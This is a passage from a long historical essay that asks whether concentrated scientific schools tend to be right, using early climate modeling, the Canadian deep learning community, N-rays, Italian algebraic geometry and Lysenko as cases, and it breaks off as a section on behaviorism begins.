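Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, at a government laboratory in Princeton, solved this problem in 1967. They modeled a single column of air, from the ground to the upper atmosphere, and required it to radiate as much energy to space as it absorbed from the Sun. They let rising air carry heat upward and held relative humidity constant, so that warmer air contained more water vapor. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021), doubling carbon dioxide from 300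 to 600 parts per million warmed the model's surface by 2.36 °C, and halving it to 150 cooled the surface by 2.28 °C. These changes are nearly equal, as the logarithmic relationship implies. Extra carbon dioxide also cooled the model's upper atmosphere, whereas a brighter Sun would have warmed the air at every height. Observers could therefore tell the two causes apart by measuring temperatures in the upper atmosphere.

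In 1979 the White House's science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences to check the theory. Nine scientists met for five days at Woods Hole, on the Massachusetts coast. The National Research Council published their report as *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), which climate scientists usually call the Charney report after the group's chairman, Jule Charney of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

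Charney, Arakawa and colleagues began with the formula ΔT = ΔQ/λ, where ΔT is the eventual warming, ΔQ is the added heating, and λ is the extra heat the Earth loses for each degree it warms. They put ΔQ at about 4 watts per square meter for a doubling of carbon dioxide, close to the modern 3.7. If nothing changed except temperature, λ would be about 4 and the warming about 1 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat and roughly doubles the warming to 2 °C. Snow and ice also melt and expose darker surfaces, which raises the likely figure to 2.4 °C. Clouds were the main uncertainty, because low clouds cool the surface and high ones probably warm it.

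The panel based its main estimate on five simulations with three-dimensional models, three from Manabe's group and two from James Hansen's at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York. The results ranged from about 2 to 3.9 °C. The panel thought Manabe's models probably understated some of the effects that amplify warming and Hansen's overstated them. It therefore took 2 °C as the lower bound and 3.5 °C, from the more realistic of Hansen's two simulations, as the upper bound. It then subtracted half a degree from the lower bound and added one degree to the upper bound to allow for error. This gave the famous range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with a most probable value near 3 °C.

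The panel had little evidence for such an influential number, and it admitted that its bounds were "at best informed guesses". Only one of the five simulations had appeared in print. Hansen and Manabe had built their models independently, but both models left out the heat that ocean currents carry, so their agreement could not rule out an error from that omission.

The review was not entirely independent of the people whose work it assessed. Bolin was on the panel and Revelle sat on the board that oversaw it, though neither Manabe nor Hansen was on the panel. The board went outside its own membership in the hope of finding unbiased views, but one scientist, Cecil Leith, belonged to both the board and the panel. The board also included a retired member of the Mobil oil company, so it was not made up only of people already convinced by the work under review.

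The estimate has held up well. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave the same best estimate of 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Four decades of work had narrowed the range, mostly by ruling out the low end.

### Testing the forecasts

The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* checks the Charney report against later measurements. In the 40 years after the panel met, carbon dioxide rose by about 21% and the world warmed by about 0.66 °C, as one would expect if doubling carbon dioxide raises temperatures by about 2.5 °C. The check is rough because the panel had warned that the oceans could delay warming by decades, so the eventual warming should be higher than what has been observed so far.

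Hausfather, Drake and colleagues ran a fuller test in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, comparing 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, meaning that statistical uncertainty could explain the difference. Of the other seven, four had predicted too much warming and three too little.

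A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because emissions differed from what the modelers assumed. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared projected and observed warming per unit of added heating, and 14 of the 17 projections passed that test. The best-known projection to fail the simpler test is the middle scenario Hansen published in 1988, the year he testified to Congress. It overestimated later warming by about 54%, largely because he expected methane and some industrial gases to increase faster than they did. His model's warming per unit of added heating was consistent with observations.

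Some of the early successes involved luck. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the air would warm at once, with no delay from the oceans, which made them too sensitive. But they left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the added heating too small, and the two errors roughly canceled. In a summary on RealClimate (2019), one of the study's authors argues that the record should increase confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". The later projections support that claim better than the earliest ones do. One of the study's authors worked at Hansen's old institute, although the team published its data and code and used five temperature records.

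Even the lucky forecasts correctly predicted warming at a time when the world seemed to have been cooling since the 1940s, and extending that trend would have meant predicting more cooling. Few theories about the future have such a record, and some skeptics of AI risk ask for models of the same kind.

The oil company Exxon's projections are interesting because its scientists had no obvious motive to predict warming. Supran and colleagues found 16 projections in company memos and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. Ten of the 16, or 63%, were consistent with later warming. The share rises to 83% if each graph or table counts once, however many scenarios it contains. The projections averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade, against 0.19 °C for the academic and government projections. Company scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, which was about right.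 In public, the company kept stressing uncertainty until at least the early 2010s.

Two of the three authors have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies, but the projections come from the company's own documents and published papers. A bigger limitation is that the projections were not really independent replication, which would require the same result from people who neither trained in the school nor depended on it. Four of the 16 projections came from outside research that Exxon's scientists passed on, and those scientists worked with academics on 11 of the other 12. The remaining one, which Exxon apparently produced alone in the early 1980s, followed later temperatures quite closely but narrowly failed the statistical test. The documents do show that people whose employer stood to lose from the theory worked through it in detail and found it sound.

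### Whether it was a concentrated school

A school of thought is concentrated only if its view is much rarer elsewhere, so the opinions of other scientists matter here. In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) searched the literature from 1965 to 1979 and found 44 papers that pointed to warming, 20 that were neutral and 7 that pointed to cooling. The cooling papers received 12% of the citations. These findings contradict the popular story that climatologists in the 1970s expected an ice age.

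These counts are limited evidence of what scientists believed, because Peterson and colleagues classed any paper that calculated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide as "warming", even if its author did not expect warming to outweigh cooling. But they also cite a 1977 survey in which 24 eminent climatologists tended to expect slight warming rather than cooling.

Some serious scientists had doubts. In 1970 the veteran climatologist Helmut Landsberg thought that carbon dioxide might at worst add 2 °C over 400 years. Hubert Lamb, who compiled records of past climates, pointed out that the theory did not explain the large natural shifts he had found since medieval times. Others thought that industrial dust and smoke would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. These doubts were reasonable while the signal was small. Charney and colleagues report that carbon dioxide rose from about 314 parts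 per million in 1958 to 334 in 1979. By the formula above, that rise added only about 0.33 watts per square meter, less than a tenth of the effect of a doubling.

The argument over dust also moved quickly once scientists had a claim to test. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that a fourfold increase in dust might trigger an ice age. Critics soon found flaws, and Schneider helped correct the estimate a few years later. By 1978 Hansen's group had added the dust from a 1963 volcanic eruption in Bali to a model, which reproduced the size and timing of the cooling that followed. The group concluded that greenhouse warming had become the stronger influence.

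Belief in warming extended beyond a few places. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1962 of drastic warming within about a century. In 1972, J. S. Sawyer correctly predicted in *Nature* that the world would warm by 0.6 °C by 2000. Influence was more concentrated, with two papers by Manabe and Wetherald receiving about a quarter of the citations that Peterson and colleagues counted for warming papers.

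The carbon dioxide theory never quite fit the definition of a concentrated school. It was a contested minority view until the mid-1950s, but Callendar, Hulburt and the few others who held it were scattered and had no common teacher or institution. By the 1970s a recognizable network of laboratories had formed, but most outsiders were undecided or already leaned the same way. The main advantages Scripps and Princeton had over others were instruments and computers. Physics Today's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997) calls the breakthrough of the 1950s an "accidental confluence of old interests and new techniques", which is a better description than the growth of a school.

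The carbon dioxide theory of climate change proved right, but its success is weak evidence that concentrated schools tend to be right. The case better illustrates what happens when evidence is scarce. Plass came to the subject from weapons research, Revelle from ocean chemistry and Manabe from weather modeling, and each could check a part of the problem that the others had not worked on.

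## The Canadian deep learning community

The people who kept working on neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s come much closer to being a concentrated school than the early climate scientists, who barely qualify. This is because most of computer science had given up on neural networks.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modeled on brain cells. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The units are arranged in layers, each layer feeds the next, and the last one gives the answer. To train a network to tell cats from dogs, programmers show it labeled pictures rather than writing rules, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

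In symbolic AI, the main alternative, programmers write down knowledge as symbols and logical rules, and the computer reasons with them step by step. For example, a medical program might have a rule that a certain type of fever and a certain blood test result together suggest a particular infection.

### How neural networks lost favor

Neural networks are an older idea than symbolic AI. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, designed the perceptron, a network that learned to recognize images. His one physical version had 400 light sensors and used electric motors to change the weights. Symbolic AI soon overtook it. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières tell the history of the two camps in *La revanche des neurones* (2018). From 1964 to 1974, a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the money that the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency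 gave to AI. Symbolic AI, the orthodox view at the time, was therefore at least as concentrated as the neural network research that later replaced it.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book on what perceptrons could not do. Their best-known example is a unit that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the unit switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1.

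An extra layer of units solves the problem, but researchers had no well-known way to train one. Neural networks were in disrepute when Geoffrey Hinton began graduate work on AI at Edinburgh in 1972, according to *Neural Net Worth* in *Communications of the ACM*.

Interest revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized a training method called backpropagation. It works backward through the network's layers from the error in its answer, using calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would alter that error. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. In 1989 Yann LeCun, a French researcher at Bell Labs in New Jersey, used the method to train a network to read handwritten postal codes, and banks later used such networks to read checks.

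Networks with many layers still trained badly, however, and in 1992 a strong competitor appeared, the support vector machine. It looks for the boundary that separates two categories by the widest margin, and it worked very well on the small datasets that researchers then had. It also had better mathematics behind it. Its error is convex, shaped like a single bowl, so a search for the lowest point will find it. A network's error has many low points, and the search may stop at one far above the lowest. One French researcher told Cardon and colleagues that the mathematicians' answer to every neural network paper was that it was not convex.

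The years from 1995 to 2007 were the worst for these researchers. Conferences rejected papers on neural networks, and another researcher recalled that when LeCun visited his laboratory, someone had to volunteer to eat lunch with LeCun.

Cardon and colleagues also used citations to compare neural networks with symbolic AI. They collected about 106,000 publications that used terms such as "perceptron" or "deep learning" and about 66,000 that used terms such as "expert system", then compared how many from each group other researchers cited over time. Symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks were clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s.

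Neural networks regained the lead just when their supporters could hardly publish, probably because neither list of search terms includes support vector machines. Networks had overtaken symbolic AI, which had failed because writing enough rules was too difficult, but they were losing to newer statistical methods. Many of the publications probably also used small networks as a ready-made tool, whereas the minority held the narrower view that large networks with many layers would learn to see and understand speech better than anything people could design by hand.

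### Toronto and CIFAR

Hinton, who is British, taught at Carnegie Mellon, a center of symbolic AI, before he moved to the University of Toronto in 1987. He said he came partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) offered him a fellowship (Do, 2025, *Reach 2025*). CIFAR brings together researchers at different universities. Hinton left for London in 1998 to set up a new research unit and returned to Toronto three years later.

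In 2004 CIFAR agreed to fund Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, a program that Hinton would direct. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) lists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and LeCun, by then at New York University, among its early members. The program aimed to work out how the brain learns to see and to build machines that learn in a similar way. From 2005 it also ran a summer school, which began with 28 students.

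The budget was small. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists $2.5 million for the first five years and another $2.5 million for a renewal in 2009, apparently in Canadian dollars. That is about $500,000 a year for researchers in several countries. His London unit had received £10 million from a British foundation.

Farrow (2019), in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*, quotes Hinton's view that the CIFAR program was "crucial" because it let good researchers exchange ideas. CIFAR published that article and had an interest in the claim, but Hinton's record supports it by listing about fifteen CIFAR workshops between 2004 and 2012. Cardon and colleagues overstate the case when they describe CIFAR as the group's only real backer, because Hinton also held a Canadian research chair worth $1.4 million over seven years and regular grants from the federal research council. Canada's steady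 support for individual researchers may have mattered as much as the program.

The group kept seeking out its critics, even though meeting so often could have made it insular. In 2007, after the main machine learning conference rejected their papers, the members held their own session alongside it and bused participants there. LeCun gave a talk asking who was afraid of non-convex functions. He argued that if networks worked in practice without a theoretical guarantee, the theory was inadequate.

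### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The test that persuaded outsiders was an annual contest, begun in 2010, that used part of ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures that online workers had labeled by hand. Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher who was herself outside the deep learning community, had led the creation of ImageNet. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, then ran it on 150,000 new pictures. The program could give five labels for each picture, and an error meant that none of the five was correct.

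In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with eight trained layers and 60 million parameters. The network was convolutional, so it looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which greatly reduced the number of parameters it had to learn. They trained it for five or six days on two graphics chips made for video games. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the full ImageNet collection, but a single network trained only on the competition's pictures still had an error rate of just 18.2%.

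Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher who had doubted neural networks, describes the reaction in Communications of the ACM. He had once told Hinton that only results on realistic pictures would convince the field. When those results arrived, people were impressed but asked whether they would extend to harder tasks, such as finding objects within a picture, and whether other groups could repeat them. Skeptics and believers tested both questions in their laboratories, and within a year or two they had confirmed that the results could be extended and repeated. A Berkeley group that included Malik adapted the Toronto network to find objects, and it beat the best existing methods.

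Researchers who had good reason to hope the school was wrong independently replicated its results. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the vast majority of entries in the 2013 contest used convolutional networks, as did almost all teams in 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rate as 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

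Opinion changed faster than in geology, where about five years passed between the first magnetic results and general agreement. Computer scientists could copy the winning method in weeks, without collecting data at sea. They also accepted it without a full explanation, as geologists had done with plate tectonics. Malik wrote in 2017 that there was still no convincing proof that the training procedure would reliably find good weights.

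Before 2012, the skeptics had a point about performance. LeCun's postal code network learned from a collection of only 9,298 digits, and on small collections of pictures, networks did no better than rival methods. Krizhevsky and colleagues concede that the networks of the 1980s fell short of their advocates' promises, and explain that the networks needed far more labeled data and computing power. LeCun had said at the time that they needed more data, but nobody could test this until a collection as large as ImageNet existed.

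Krizhevsky and colleagues recall a worse objection in a preface to the 2017 reprint of their paper: a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun on the grounds that a neural network could give no insight into how to design a vision system. Their account comes from the side that won the argument, but Malik remembers a similar mood. There was a standing joke that having "neural networks" in the title lowered a paper's chance of acceptance.

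### Which bet paid off

The school's central claim was that a large network with many layers, given enough examples, would learn what programmers had been designing by hand. Evidence convinced outsiders that this was true, so the school was vindicated.

Another of the community's ideas, pretraining on unlabeled data, mattered less than its members expected. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a method that trained a deep network one layer at a time to capture patterns in unlabeled data, then trained the whole network on labeled examples. Pretraining did much to revive interest in deep networks, because many researchers believed that such networks could not learn if their weights started at random. Malik writes that the group's work on unlabeled data had little success on the problems the field cared about. The network that won in 2012 started with random weights and learned entirely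 from labeled pictures, without pretraining.

Krizhevsky and colleagues still expected unlabeled data to help once computing power grew faster than the supply of labeled data. They were right that it would help, but wrong about the training method. Modern language models learn mostly from unlabeled text by predicting the next word, but their layers are trained together rather than one at a time.

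By late 2026, deep learning systems can converse on almost any subject and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Few members of the school predicted anything so broad in 2004, when they were mainly trying to get computers to recognize objects and speech.

Their hopes for understanding the brain are harder to judge. Sandusky quotes a 1992 article in which Hinton predicted that work on neural networks would make sense of a mass of data about the brain and lead to many new applications. The work did lead to many applications, but researchers still don't know whether the brain learns in anything like the way these networks do.

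### How Canadian it was

Of the three best-known members, only Hinton and Bengio were based in Canada. LeCun spent a year in Toronto as a young researcher, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, but he did his main work in New Jersey and New York. Malik's list of the "true believers" who persisted also includes Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group was in Switzerland. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima had designed a network with the basic layout of a convolutional one in 1980. Li's pictures and the graphics chips came from the United States.

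Few researchers believed in these networks, though. One researcher told Cardon and colleagues that only about five laboratories in the world could get them to work. The group therefore counts as a concentrated school because its members worked at a few institutions, though not all in one country. The label "Canadian" fits where the group met and where much of its money came from.

The label also leaves out people who feel they deserve more of the credit. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, but Schmidhuber has long complained that they and their admirers neglect earlier inventors, including his own group.

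Schmidhuber has a good case about who came first. Cardon and colleagues note that Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970, Paul Werbos in 1974 and LeCun in 1985 all described versions of backpropagation before the famous 1986 paper. Schmidhuber's group published work on fast convolutional networks for recognizing images in 2011, a year before Toronto won the contest.

The main argument against him is that inventing a method is different from showing people that it works. Understanding AI agrees that Hinton and his colleagues did not discover backpropagation but credits them with popularizing it. Malik thinks their version had more influence because it came with a theory of how a mind might store knowledge. The Toronto group also acknowledged earlier work. The 2017 reprint of Krizhevsky and colleagues' paper cites Fukushima, Linnainmaa, Werbos and two papers from Schmidhuber's group, and acknowledges that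 its design resembles one of that group's.

Who wins this argument hardly matters for judging the school. If Schmidhuber is right, people in Finland, Japan and Switzerland arrived at much the same methods without depending on Toronto, which makes it less likely that the belief in neural networks was only a local habit kept up by mutual agreement.

### The minorities that lost

Hinton gave Do this advice for researchers: "You shouldn't give up on your belief until you understand why you are wrong." It served him well, but a researcher with a hopeless idea could also follow it. Successful minorities in AI are easier to remember, and nobody seems to have counted the ones that were equally stubborn but wrong.

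One project that people do remember is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in Texas in 1984. His team tried to write down common sense as facts and logical rules, and kept going for decades after most of the field had abandoned the approach. They wrote millions of rules, but the project has had little influence on the AI systems people use now.

A count would also depend on when someone made it. In 2005 a fair judge might well have listed deep neural networks as a failure, along with Cyc. Lenat could say his system needed more rules, just as LeCun said his needed more data. An outsider would have had trouble telling which explanation was right, though perhaps one clue was that banks were already using LeCun's networks to read checks.

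## N-rays in Nancy and the Italian school of algebraic geometry

On March 23, 1903, René Blondlot, a respected professor of physics at the University of Nancy in eastern France, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named the N-ray after the city. The rays did not exist, but Bloch (1986), in *René Blondlot et les Rayons N*, counts 25 more publications by Blondlot in less than three years and nearly 300 articles by about a hundred other researchers.

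Blondlot had been testing whether X-rays are polarized, meaning that they vibrate in a preferred direction. His detector was a small electric spark, which he expected to brighten when X-rays reached it at the right angle. It seemed to brighten where, by his reasoning, X-rays could not be the cause, so he concluded that another kind of ray was responsible. This was less rash than it now sounds, because physicists had discovered X-rays in 1895 and radioactivity in 1896, and another new ray would have surprised few of them.

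Blondlot and his colleagues soon reported N-rays coming from gas lamps, the Sun, warm stones and a bent cane. Augustin Charpentier, who taught medical physics in Nancy, said he detected them from muscles and nerves and thought he could trace the outline of a living heart. Jean Becquerel, whose father had discovered radioactivity, reported that anesthetics stopped metals from emitting N-rays.

### Judging brightness by eye

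To detect N-rays, an observer sat in a dark room and judged whether a faint spark or a glowing screen had become slightly brighter. The spark flickered on its own, by about 25% according to the American physicist Robert Wood. Hines reprints Wood's report in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays*. In 1904 Blondlot advised observers to view the light from the corner of the eye. People do see dim light better that way, but it made it even harder to tell a real change from an expected one.

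The German physicist Otto Lummer had already proposed in November 1903 that the changes came from the eye, which uses different cells in dim and bright light. Laki reports in *The One-Dimensionality of Scientific Relativism* that Lummer later said he could imitate the effects almost exactly without any source of rays.

Blondlot also had photographs in which the spark looked brighter under N-rays. But the experimenter who made them moved the photographic plate back and forth by hand every five seconds, knowing which side was supposed to come out brighter. Holding it a fraction of a second longer on that side each time could have produced the difference.

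*An Investigation of N-Rays*, by the Indiana physicists Ramsey and Haseman, describes how easily such an error could arise. They hung a lead screen on cords to swing it between the lamp and the spark. When the screen blocked the supposed rays, the spark dimmed, and they thought weeks of work had paid off. Then they adjusted the apparatus and got the opposite result. The weight of the swinging screen was tilting the table very slightly, which disturbed the coil that powered the spark. After some months all their results were negative.

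They still hesitated to say that the French were wrong, because they could not believe that men with worldwide reputations would publish something they were unsure of. But they noticed that, until very recently, every successful experimenter had been French. The only English-speaking exception they knew of was F. E. Hackett, who published in Dublin.

By Laki's count, at least 40 researchers, mostly in Nancy and Paris, reported confirming the rays. Physicists in Germany, Britain and the United States generally failed to confirm them. The confirmations were much weaker evidence than 40 independent replications, since many came from Blondlot's colleagues and most relied on the same judgment by eye by people who knew what they were supposed to see.

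Local pride probably helped the belief to spread. Bloch describes joy in the Nancy press, whose science correspondent worked in Blondlot's laboratory but soon stopped believing in the rays. Nancy had been close to the German border since France lost the war of 1870–71, and Hines suggests that the French may have wanted a discovery to match the German discovery of X-rays. The University of California Press summary of the historian Mary Jo Nye's book on French science outside Paris describes how civic pride and regional industry funded provincial laboratories. That gave Nancy a reason to celebrate Blondlot, but it does not explain why people in Paris also believed in the rays.

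Bloch puts some of the blame on Blondlot's assistant, a skilled mechanic with no training in physics who probably saw whatever he was told to see. As attempts to detect the rays abroad kept failing, some of Blondlot's circle said only "Latin" eyes could see them, claiming that fog had dulled English eyes and beer had dulled German ones.

### Wood's visit

Wood, who had failed to find the rays himself, visited Blondlot's laboratory on September 21, 1904. He could not see the spark brighten, and his hosts told him his eyes were not sensitive enough. So he asked them to watch the screen and say when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They reported the screen turning bright and dark while his hand was still, and when he moved it, the changes they reported were unrelated to its movements.

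Wood next watched an experiment in which an aluminum prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. The observer found the bright spots by moving a thin line of luminous paint across it. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer kept finding the bright spots in the same places. Wood also replaced a steel file, which supposedly gave off rays that sharpened eyesight, with a piece of wood of the same size. His colleague reported the same improvement.

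*Nature* published Wood's letter eight days after the visit, and a French translation appeared in October. Nye, whom Hines quotes, found that the French Academy of Sciences received only one more confirming account in the following years.

Laki is more critical of Wood than most writers. Following the sociologist Malcolm Ashmore, he points out that Wood's own account is the only evidence for the prism story, and that nobody could repeat the trick once the victims had read about it. He also finds it suspicious that Wood reported no correct answers, since someone guessing should sometimes be right.

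The second complaint is weaker than it looks. In one test Wood asked his hosts three times which way round he had placed the prism, and they were wrong every time. Someone guessing between two positions would get all three wrong one time in eight, while someone who could see the rays and was right nine times out of ten would do so one time in a thousand. If Wood reported the three trials honestly, they alone give a likelihood ratio of 125 to 1 against the rays.

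Laki mainly argues that the two sides had different standards. Blondlot treated a trained eye as part of the instrument, while his critics wanted instruments that worked without any human skill, and Laki thinks no neutral evidence could settle which standard was better. But a blind test would have been fair to both, because Blondlot could still have used trained observers. The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907) describes one that the French journal *Revue Scientifique* proposed. Some sealed boxes would hold lead and others that looked the same would hold tempered steel, a supposed source of N-rays, and Blondlot or his assistants would say which was which. Blondlot refused, saying that the phenomena were too delicate.

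The French psychologist Henri Piéron later counted 176 original papers on N-rays between 1903 and 1906 and blamed belief in the rays on autosuggestion. Blondlot retired early in 1909 and, according to Bloch, believed in N-rays until he died in 1930. Almost everyone else had given up on them by 1906, so the school was refuted.

### What the Italian geometers studied

Mathematicians can rely on flawed proofs for much longer, even when their conclusions are true. From about 1885 to 1935, a group centered on Rome led the world in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes that polynomial equations describe. Its leaders, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi, worked mainly on surfaces, such as the sphere described by x² + y² + z² = 1.

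The Italian geometers wanted to know which surfaces are essentially the same. The circle is a simpler example of this kind of equivalence. For any number t, the point with x = (1 − t²)/(1 + t²) and y = 2t/(1 + t²) lies on the circle, and these formulas give every point except one. The circle is therefore equivalent to a straight line, with t marking the position along the line. A surface is called rational if similar formulas in two variables match it to a plane, apart from some exceptional points and curves.

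In the 1890s Castelnuovo found a test for whether a smooth surface is rational. It is rational exactly when two whole numbers calculated from it, called q and P₂, are both zero. Enriques found a surface that passed an easier test but was not rational. By 1914 the two men had sorted all algebraic surfaces into four broad classes that mathematicians still use.

The leaders of the Italian school had close personal ties. Enriques studied in Pisa and Rome, then worked in Turin with Corrado Segre, who also taught Severi (Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, *Enriques, Federigo*, 2008). Enriques's sister married Castelnuovo in 1896 (MacTutor, *Abramo Giulio Umberto Federigo Enriques*). The group fits the definition of a concentrated school only loosely, because mathematicians abroad admired and used its theorems. Its contested view was about how much of a proof an experienced geometer could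 leave to intuition.

That intuition was often very good. Castelnuovo recalled that he and Enriques had built up a large stock of example surfaces and tested their ideas against them. But examples can miss awkward cases that a proof has to cover. The American mathematician David Mumford considered Castelnuovo fully rigorous and Enriques open about the gaps in his arguments, but thought Severi's later work unreliable.

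### The completeness theorem and other faulty proofs

The completeness theorem is about how curves can move on a surface. Some families of curves come from changing the coefficients of a single equation. On certain surfaces a curve can also move in other ways, and the theorem implies that the number of these extra directions is q, which also appears in Castelnuovo's test.

Enriques published a proof in 1904, and Severi published another in 1905. Enriques wrongly assumed, in effect, that if a curve can move an infinitely small distance in some direction, it can keep moving. The equation x² = 0 shows why this can fail. Its only solution is 0, but if x moves from 0 to a tiny number ε, x² becomes ε², which is so much smaller than ε that a first-order calculation ignores it. The calculation therefore suggests that x can move when it cannot.

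Severi pointed out the gap in 1921, but his own proof was also flawed. Henri Poincaré had already proved the main result, the formula for the number of extra directions, using calculus instead. Enriques and Severi kept trying to find a geometric proof, and quarreled bitterly about it. In the 1940s Guido Zappa, a student of Severi's, found curves for which the theorem fails in its broadest form.

A fully algebraic proof of the correct version became possible only with methods that Alexander Grothendieck developed in France around 1960, which distinguish a first step from a real movement. In 1955 Jun-ichi Igusa had found that the formula can fail in number systems where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. This showed that intuition was not enough, because an argument that applied equally well to those systems and to ordinary numbers could not be right.

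Severi had great power over Italian mathematics by the 1930s. The Fascist government had appointed him to its new national academy in 1929, and he founded a national institute for advanced mathematics in 1939. The racial laws of 1938 excluded Castelnuovo and Enriques, who were both Jewish, from academic life, which removed two of the few people in Italy with the standing to correct Severi.

Most of the repairs came from abroad. Oscar Zariski had studied in Rome under Castelnuovo, who told him that the school's methods had reached a dead end. Zariski moved to the United States in 1927. While writing a survey of the Italian results, published in 1935, he became unhappy with the proofs and spent much of the following decade rebuilding the subject on modern algebra. Bartel van der Waerden was doing similar work in Germany.

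The French mathematician André Weil had a more practical reason to want secure foundations. In 1940 he announced a proof of a famous conjecture about counting the solutions of equations, but it depended on Italian geometry that nobody had securely established for the number systems he needed. He published a book to supply the foundations in 1946 and a complete proof in 1948.

Many of the school's theorems survived. Kunihiko Kodaira confirmed and extended the classification of surfaces in the 1960s. In 1921 Severi claimed that all plane curves with the same degree and number of simple crossings belong to one connected family, as long as they do not split into separate curves. His proof was faulty, but Joe Harris proved the claim in 1986.

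Other claims were false. In 1946 Severi argued that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, points where it looks like two cones meeting at their tips. Fifty years later Wolf Barth constructed one with 65. Severi had also claimed in 1934 that a limited number of parameters could describe all the sets of points on a surface, if certain sets are treated as equivalent. In 1968 Mumford proved this false for a large class of surfaces.

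Most of the Italian school's results as of 1930 were correct, but its proofs were often unreliable. Later mathematicians absorbed the school's work, keeping most of the theorems and many of the ideas but dropping the reliance on intuition.

### Who found the errors

Lummer objected to N-rays within eight months of the first announcement, and Wood's letter appeared 18 months after it. Severi noticed the gap in the proof of the completeness theorem after 17 years, and mathematicians took about another 40 to fill it using algebra.

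The difference probably arose mainly because outsiders could check Blondlot's claim. Any physicist with a spark and a dark room could look for N-rays, and failing to see them was evidence against the claim. Examples cannot reveal a faulty proof of a true theorem, because they all agree with the theorem. Few people could follow the Italian arguments closely enough to find the gaps, and many of them had learned the subject from the Italians. This may be why Severi, Zappa and Zariski, who all trained in the school, found so many of its problems, whereas foreigners did most to show that N-rays did not exist.

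### Lysenko and agreement by force

The Soviet state imposed a false theory of heredity on biologists who already had good evidence against it. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from Ukraine, denied that genes exist and held that plants pass on changes they acquire during their lives. He won Stalin's support by promising to improve harvests quickly. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist and a critic of Lysenko, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Universities then stopped teaching genetics, and many geneticists lost their jobs.

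This is weak evidence about schools that people join freely. A Soviet biologist in 1950 had to profess Lysenko's theory whether or not it was true, so that agreement had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Private opinion was different. Some physics institutes sheltered geneticists, and in 1955 about 300 scientists signed a letter to the Party's leaders against Lysenko. He kept his influence until Nikita Khrushchev, who had also protected him, fell from power in October 1964. Geneticists had known all along what was wrong with the theory, and they spent most of the 16 years after the 1948 meeting waiting until they could safely say so.

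## American behaviorism against European ethology and Gestalt psychology

Three schools disagreed about how to explain behavior. Behaviorism was mainly American, Gestalt psychology began in Germany, and ethology developed in Austria, the Netherlands and later Britain. The animal behavior that psychologists reported in the early 20th century was real, unlike the changes in brightness that Blondlot and his colleagues reported, but it depended partly on the tasks the psychologists had set.

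### Three programs

John Watson, at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, launched behaviorism with a manifesto in 1913. According to *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism* (Braat, Engelen et al., 2020), most behaviorists agreed that psychology should be a natural science, study behavior instead of the mind, and use only evidence that anyone can observe. The last rule excluded introspection, in which people report on their own experience. Clark Hull at Yale tried to deduce behavior from formal laws, while B. F. Skinner, at Minnesota and later Harvard, preferred to look for regularities in the behavior itself.

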